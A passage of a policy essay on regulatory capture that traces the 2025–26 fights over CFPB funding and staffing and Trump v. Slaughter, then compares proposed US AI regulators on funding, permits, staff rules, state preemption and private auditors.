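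In March 2026 Judge Edward Davila in California also found the refusal to request money unlawful. According to Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026), he ordered the bureau to keep requesting whatever amount the director finds reasonably necessary. That order protects the bureau's access to money but leaves the amount largely to the director. Berry (2026) reported in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* that a third judge ruled against the funding halt in September.

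Staffing remains in dispute. Gradler proposed in a memo to keep 556 employees, and argued that obeying the new cap without job cuts was "mathematically impossible". That was true of the 2025 budget, but by March 2026 the workforce had fallen to 1,174, which would cost about $359 million at the average pay in that budget. The bureau has other expenses, so the cap may have required some further savings, but it probably does not explain the whole plan. Gradler also cited the leadership's "discretionary priorities".

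| Division | Staff in March 2026 | Staff to keep | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 142 | 125 | 88% |
| Consumer response and education | 127 | 90 | 71% |
| Enforcement | 137 | 50 | 36% |
| Supervision (inspecting firms) | 350 | 77 | 22% |
| Whole bureau | 1,174 | 556 | 47% |

The lesson for anyone drafting a statute is that vague duties gave the bureau's leadership much more room to cut than specific ones did. An appeals court had allowed layoffs in April 2025 only of employees the bureau had determined it did not need for its statutory work. The law requires the bureau to run a complaints hotline and database and to respond to consumers on time. It also requires supervision and enforcement but, as the Federal Reserve OIG notes, sets no minimum number of inspections or investigations.

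In June 2026 an appeals court sent the layoff case back to the trial judge but refused to let the cuts resume, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). Later that month the bureau told roughly 450 employees outside Washington to move there or lose their jobs. It has since delayed the order. According to a critical letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the bureau has not dropped the plan.

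None of this proves that industry captured the bureau. Industry groups had long opposed it, but so had many Republican politicians, who may have acted on their own convictions. Bagley quotes a remark by the political scientists Kay Schlozman and John Tierney that fits better. They wrote that the Environmental Protection Agency of the early 1980s "was not so much captured by industry as donated to it" by the Reagan administration. Most of Barkow's features help an agency whose leaders want to resist capture, but do much less when the agency's own head wants to shrink it.

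### White House review and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Two of the traditional features have also lost most of their effect. In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 required independent agencies to submit their significant draft rules to OIRA. No statute guaranteed their earlier exemption from this review, so the President could end it by executive order. The order also gave the White House budget office more control over the agencies' spending and required their staff to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covered its supervision of banks.

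Removal protection took longer to undo. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats on the FTC because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld removal protection for FTC commissioners. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who uses it. An agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf.

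The majority also observed that agencies independent of the President are still subject to politics. It quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, which said that protecting an agency from the President tends to increase Congress's control over it. Barkow had used much the same point to argue for further protections, while the Court treated it as a reason not to regret the loss of removal rules.

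In *Trump v. Cook*, which the Court decided on the same day, five of the nine justices upheld the rule that a President needs cause to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. The Court justified the exception by the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which it linked to the early national banks. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the general rule. The exception may also offer little protection, since the Court declined to define cause, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings*. It does not cover the CFPB, which is within the Federal Reserve System but has no role in monetary policy.

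Emergency rulings had already let the President dismiss members of the CPSC, according to the ABA Journal, so its commissioners had in practice lost their protection from removal. The President's power to dismiss commissioners also weakens rules on party balance. The FTC dismissals left no Democrat on the commission to publish a dissent, and a President who can remove the minority's members can prevent the dissents that Barkow valued as a fire alarm.

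The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a commission to have a quorum, or a supermajority that includes the minority party, before it acts. These rules can block a bad decision but can't force a reluctant agency to act.

### Whether the other features avoid constitutional disputes

Barkow ended her article by claiming that the equalizing features, unlike removal protection, do not spark core constitutional debates about the separation of powers. As a forecast of litigation, this was wrong. A challenge to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding reached the Supreme Court, and the argument over "combined earnings" revived the question of how far Congress can let an agency draw money outside regular appropriations. Berry reports that the latest judge found the funding halt unconstitutional as well as unlawful, so the separation of powers is now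 also being used to defend the bureau.

It has held up much better as a forecast of which features would survive in court. Courts rejected removal protection in 2020 and again in 2026, but upheld independent funding in 2024 and in all three of the later rulings.

*Slaughter* may still threaten some of the other design features. The decision left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers from dismissal by the President. A public advocate inside a federal agency could well be such an officer, so a statute restricting the advocate's dismissal would invite a challenge. A power to send testimony to Congress without White House clearance is also in tension with the majority's view that officers remain under the President's supervision. State enforcement looks safer, since state attorneys general do not work for the President. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party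 AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes that the decision rules out a federal AI agency whose commissioners the President cannot dismiss at will.

### Bagley's alternative

Bagley doubted that Congress would redesign captured agencies, since voters rarely notice how an agency is organised and the firms that benefit from a weak one would fight reform. His example is the CPSC. Congress changed its powers in 2008 only after an outcry over lead paint in toys, and even then did not attempt the overhaul he thought it needed. The CFPB's history complicates his argument, because Congress was willing to change that agency's funding, but did so to reduce it.

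The investigative body Bagley proposed instead would probably sit inside the White House budget office. Congress's auditors usually work at the request of committees that may be part of the problem, and inspectors general concentrate on fraud and waste. The new body would examine meetings with industry, campaign donations, job offers and enforcement patterns, and assess whether the agency would have done its job more vigorously without the pressure. Bagley thinks the body would be hard to capture because it would watch so many industries.

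Its reports could lead to action without Congress. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Obama administration used existing powers to split the Minerals Management Service into three agencies, each with one mission. Congress could also require its committees to hold hearings on the reports. Bagley mentions a stronger version, in which the body's proposals would take effect unless Congress objected, but considers it too early to try. His model was a commission on Medicare costs that Congress had just created. Congress abolished that commission in 2018, before any members had been appointed.

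Bagley accepts that a hostile administration would ignore the investigator wherever it was housed, but he prefers the White House because a report from there would attract attention and be hard for a President to disown. In 2025 the head of the White House budget office was also running the CFPB, so an investigator in Bagley's preferred location would have had to report on its own boss. An inspector general instead gave the account of the bureau's stop-work orders, at the request of members of Congress, about 18 months after the orders.

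## Proposed AI agencies measured against the features

The leading proposals for AI regulators do not appear to cite Barkow or Carpenter and Moss. Wei and colleagues cite Barkow but did not design an agency. Wilf-Townsend, who argues for private auditors, mentions neither work. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an essay on plans for an industry-funded body, also mentions neither.

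Many of the same features appear anyway. The AI Now Institute, a research group, warns about fee funding and the revolving door without mentioning Barkow. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed that AI companies protect their safety teams from removal and fund them separately. He pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive chose the advisory group that the board relied on for warnings about dangerous models. Caputo also wanted outside regulation, which seems sensible because a company can usually withdraw protections it has granted its staff. These similarities don't show that anyone borrowed from Barkow, because fees and job limits are common in American statutes.

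### Three proposals compared

The most detailed proposal is now mainly of historical interest. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a model bill for a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and the group followed it with a new bill a year later. Under the first bill, the agency would have sorted AI systems by risk, and developers of high-risk systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, release and possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The blogger thezvi went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

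In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

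Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more restrictive bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Work on systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations would pause until the department was ready, and companies would then need a charter to build or sell them (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). According to Cappelletti (2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

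In the table, "open" marks points that the published summaries and commentary do not settle. The full text of a bill may settle some of them.

| Feature | 2024 model bill | FINRA-style body | Sanders–Casar department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One head, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms | Open (at FINRA, public governors outnumber industry's) | Cabinet-level, with an expert advisory board |
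| Funding | Application fees, with some exemptions; amounts open | Industry money; terms open | Open |
| Staff rules | For senior staff: no AI shares, no job at a leading AI lab in the previous three years, no lobbying for three years afterwards | Open | Open |
| Outside vetoes | Companies can appeal to a board and then to the courts | Might report to the SEC; veto powers open | Open |
| States | Open | Open | Open |
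| Information powers | Monthly tests of medium-risk systems, tracking of advanced hardware, yearly statistics for Congress | Access to models before release | Plans before development, monitoring throughout a system's life |
| Public advocate | A deputy administrator for public interest | Open | Open |

The 2024 bill comes closest to Barkow's list, mainly because of its deputy administrator for public interest. Jules Robins, whose comments thezvi published, welcomed a second official with legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough. Robins also noted that confidentiality could stop the deputy from doing the job. That could be a serious weakness, since state utility advocates, by comparison, have a legal right to see everything a company files.

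Such a deputy might also have balanced an appeals process that favoured applicants. Three randomly chosen judges would have decided each application, and a rejected company could have gone to the appeals board and then the courts. This looked backwards to thezvi, because wrongly approving a dangerous model is worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one. But companies can't easily cultivate the judges who will decide their cases if those judges are chosen at random.

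The head of the Sanders–Casar department would have no protection against removal, since a President can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their plan, Sanders and Casar promise independent scientific and technical advice from the advisory board. But giving technical advice is different from arguing the public's side, and Barkow doubted that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's advisory board could replace a full-time advocate.

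The bill's most interesting feature, which isn't on Barkow's list, is a pause that would begin at once and end only when the department had a full staff and clear rules. When Congress underfunded the Consumer Product Safety Commission, manufacturers faced fewer rules. If Congress underfunded this department, developers would stay under the pause, so they would have a strong reason to want it funded. They would have an equally strong reason to want minimal rules quickly, and a President who agreed could replace a secretary who resisted. Much therefore depends on who decides that the rules are good enough to end the pause, a point missing from the sponsors' summary.

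As part of the executive branch, the department would normally have to send its major draft rules to OIRA. The Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* presents this review as a defence against capture, much as Livermore and Revesz do. It may work for routine rules, but a cost-benefit analysis of rules meant to prevent rare disasters depends almost entirely on the assumed probability of a disaster, and developers hold much of the information needed to argue about that probability.

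### Who would pay

Industry funding is the best-known part of the FINRA model and probably the easiest to get wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator has a fixed annual budget of $200 million and charges it to five developers in proportion to their revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Fee | Fee if A leaves | Fee if no one may pay over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $120 million | none | $50 million |
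| B | $30 billion | $60 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| C | $6 billion | $12 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| D | $3 billion | $6 million | $15 million | $37.5 million |
| E | $1 billion | $2 million | $5 million | $12.5 million |

Developer A pays 60% of the regulator's budget, which takes only 0.2% of A's revenue. If membership is voluntary, A can threaten to leave. The regulator would then either lose $120 million or have to charge the other four developers 2.5 times as much, which would give them a reason to leave too. If the law requires A to pay, A can't make this threat, and even a collapse in A's revenue would only shift the charge to the other four.

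Limiting any one developer's share would work badly here. With a 25% limit, the small firms D and E would pay 1.25% of their revenue, fifteen times A's rate of about 0.08%. The regulator would depend less on A, but the limit would give A an advantage over newcomers. Compulsory fees and a reserve to cover late payment would work better.

Now suppose the law approves two overseers, each funded by its own clients' fees, and lets developers choose between them. One oversees A, C and E and collects $134 million. If A switches, that overseer loses about 90% of its income. Barkow saw the same regulator shopping in banking, but an AI overseer might have even fewer other clients to fund it. Paying the fees into a common pool and having a public body assign the overseers would remove the problem.

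Compulsory fees can still give firms leverage over a regulator if the firms negotiate the terms. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that user fees pay for 65% of the Food and Drug Administration's work. Drug companies cannot choose a different American regulator, but every five years they negotiate with the FDA over how it will use the fees. The agency then reports to them on its spending and deadlines. AI Now argues that this makes the FDA answerable to the companies it reviews. The arrangement does not prove that any particular drug approval was wrong. An AI statute could easily avoid it by setting the fee formula itself and requiring the agency to send its performance reports to Congress.

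Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar all industry funding for the people who define "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Finding a neutral source of money for the standard-setters would be difficult. If Congress funded them through its yearly budget, they would face the pressure that weakened the product safety commission. A compulsory levy fixed by statute seems safer than voluntary contributions or yearly appropriations, but it would reduce democratic control, a drawback Barkow accepted in exchange for independent funding.

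An AI regulator might need computing power from the industry as well as money. The AI Now Institute points out that testing AI systems will probably require cloud computing, and that the main American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) also sell products that need oversight. Barkow's list doesn't cover this problem. A designer could give the agency its own computers, or at least contracts that no single provider can cut off.

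The statute also has to define which companies pay fees. In 2023 the White House set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which, according to AI Now, was just above the largest model then in use and so covered no existing system. If companies owe fees only above a threshold, they have a reason to keep their training runs just below it. The 2024 model bill would have required the agency to review its high-risk thresholds every year, which helps but also gives firms an annual opportunity to lobby for changes.

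### Permits and newcomers

Critics of AI licensing worry more about established companies using regulation to keep out competitors than about lax enforcement. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* argues that these companies would help write the first rules and benefit from raising their rivals' costs. It also argues that regulators that write rules for a single industry are the most prone to capture, because the agency and the industry both want to avoid disruption. The article offers no data for that ranking, but the mechanism is plausible, and large developers did call for licensing in 2023.

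The agency in the 2024 model bill would have scored each application partly on the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation, which established companies have more of. thezvi, who supported much of the bill, feared that this could lock out newcomers or let officials deny a permit to someone they disliked. The bill did exempt some applicants from fees and offered a form of under two pages for specialised systems such as weather forecasting. Fixed safety requirements would leave less room for favouritism than scores, but companies can get round them more easily, and thezvi thought that rules able to withstand this would have to be much stricter overall.

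Permits could also hurt some competitors even without capture. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, shut the model down or stop others from removing its safeguards. According to thezvi, an openly released high-risk model would fail most of the bill's criteria for release. Closed developers would benefit, but that alone would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

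R Street prefers existing agencies, which already know about transport, medicine and other fields where people use AI. This is a good argument against one regulator for every use of AI. It is a weaker argument against an agency that examines only the most capable models, because an expert in car safety has no special knowledge of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a memo from the technology policy group SCSP, lists similar trade-offs. A new agency gathers expertise in one place but may struggle to hire, while an office inside an existing agency costs less but inherits that agency's outlook.

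The stronger an agency's powers, the more reason voters have to want control over it. The 2024 bill would have let the agency decide which advanced models could exist, under criteria it mostly wrote itself. In an emergency, the President could also have halted work on frontier AI or seized model weights for up to a year without Congress. thezvi accepted the need for such powers but wanted Congress to be able to correct overreach or capture by insiders. Protecting the agency's money and records is compatible with that oversight, as long as Congress can still overturn the agency's rules.

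Clearly written powers also matter because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to give an AI agency express authority to interpret its statute and settle major questions. Without that authority, a well-funded developer could challenge the agency in court over every vague term.

### Who would work there

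The 2024 bill would have barred people from senior posts if they had worked at a leading AI lab in the previous three years. Even thezvi, who worries about the revolving door, thought the bill's conflict rules might be too harsh. The rules would exclude many of the people who know how developers build current systems, and three-year-old knowledge is of limited use in this field. To compensate, the bill offered faster hiring and, for many posts, 150% of normal government base pay. These terms might attract some researchers, but the pay would rarely match a leading lab's.

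A limit on later jobs is easier to defend. It does not turn away people who already have the knowledge. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the Food and Drug Administration. While in office he had promoted cheaper follow-on versions of biologic drugs, of which Pfizer is a leading maker. This doesn't show that he acted for Pfizer's benefit, but a waiting period would have removed the suspicion. AI Now concedes that such limits can also cost an agency talented staff. (A ban on recent industry employees does have one advantage over a waiting period, since it also guards against the shared outlook that Kwak called cultural capture.)

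Another option is to borrow staff. SCSP considered a small permanent team with visiting fellows from companies and universities, which would be cheaper and keep the agency's knowledge current. But companies might hesitate to submit their systems for fear of exposing trade secrets to a competitor's employee. Nguyen and colleagues prefer to make evaluation a career of its own, with scholarships in return for public service and rules that stop people from using it as a route to a job at a lab. That would take years, so an agency that opened soon would still have to hire from the industry. Until then, good pay and limits on the jobs staff can take after they leave look like the best compromise.

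### State laws and federal preemption

Under Barkow's federal floor, states could add to whatever a national AI agency required. Several current proposals would instead preempt state AI laws, or override them with federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint in June 2026 that would write recent state laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into federal law and then preempt the states. A House bill, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (Congress Docket, 2025), would impose a temporary moratorium on certain state laws that restrict AI models. The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to preempt state rules on how companies design and train models but leave general laws, such as consumer protection,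 in place.

OpenAI's plan might do the public little harm at first, since the federal rules would copy what the states had already done. It would do more harm later if new dangers appeared or the federal regulator grew lax and no state could respond.

There is a reasonable case for preemption, because a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a single strict state could set policy for people who cannot vote there. This argument is stronger for rules about training than for audits or incident reports, which a company can provide to one state without changing its product elsewhere. The fear of fifty conflicting laws also looks exaggerated so far. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus among state laws and bills, which focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. The states moved toward it while the federal government opposed their efforts,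 the situation in which Barkow thought a floor would be most useful.

Exceptions for "generally applicable" laws would protect fewer laws than they seem to. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that the phrase is supposed to mean laws that do not single out AI, but that experts barely agree on what it covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are specifically about AI, so they would probably fall outside the exception. Firms could argue in court over whether other laws qualify.

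The President also has no authority over the officials who will administer New York's RAISE Act, although a governor may put similar pressure on them. If Congress insists on a single national standard, it could let state attorneys general enforce it, which would keep some of the benefit of a federal minimum that states can exceed.

### Private auditors

Wilf-Townsend thinks *Slaughter* strengthens the case for private overseers. Earlier supporters stressed speed and pay, since a private auditor can hire scarce experts more easily than a government department can. He adds that private auditors could provide some of the political insulation that Congress can no longer give a commission. The President cannot dismiss an auditor's leaders by letter, and the government could grant long licences and revoke them only through a formal process.

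Wilf-Townsend's examples come from 2026. In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the move. In June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, which in practice forced it to withdraw them entirely. Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern behind it. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government has good reasons to worry about cyberattacks. But independent testers could have given the public better information than the government's undisclosed evidence and the company's self-interested reply.

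In these cases officials put pressure on a company, whereas capture involves companies putting pressure on officials. An auditor may be safe from the President and still depend on the developer that hired it. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges this and describes a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors chosen and paid by the factories they audited systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and monitored them better, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate, failed in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis.

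The Gujarat study is the best evidence here for the common pool in the funding example, but it may not fully apply to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed. A careless auditor is also much harder to catch in AI. A second inspector can remeasure a chimney, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that AI evaluation has no settled science and that a model may change between tests. The AI Now Institute adds that consulting firms often work for a regulator and the industry at the same time, so a statute would have to bar auditors from selling other services to the developers they examine.

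Private oversight is nevertheless spreading. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, and Connecticut has created a pilot programme for state-approved verification organisations. Voters have even less control over a private auditor than over an independent commission, so Wilf-Townsend would keep a federal agency as the final check. The courts might require one anyway, because they limit how much government power Congress can give to private bodies. But the President would control that agency, and could pressure auditors when their licences came up for renewal. Longer licences would reduce this risk but make a bad auditor harder to remove.
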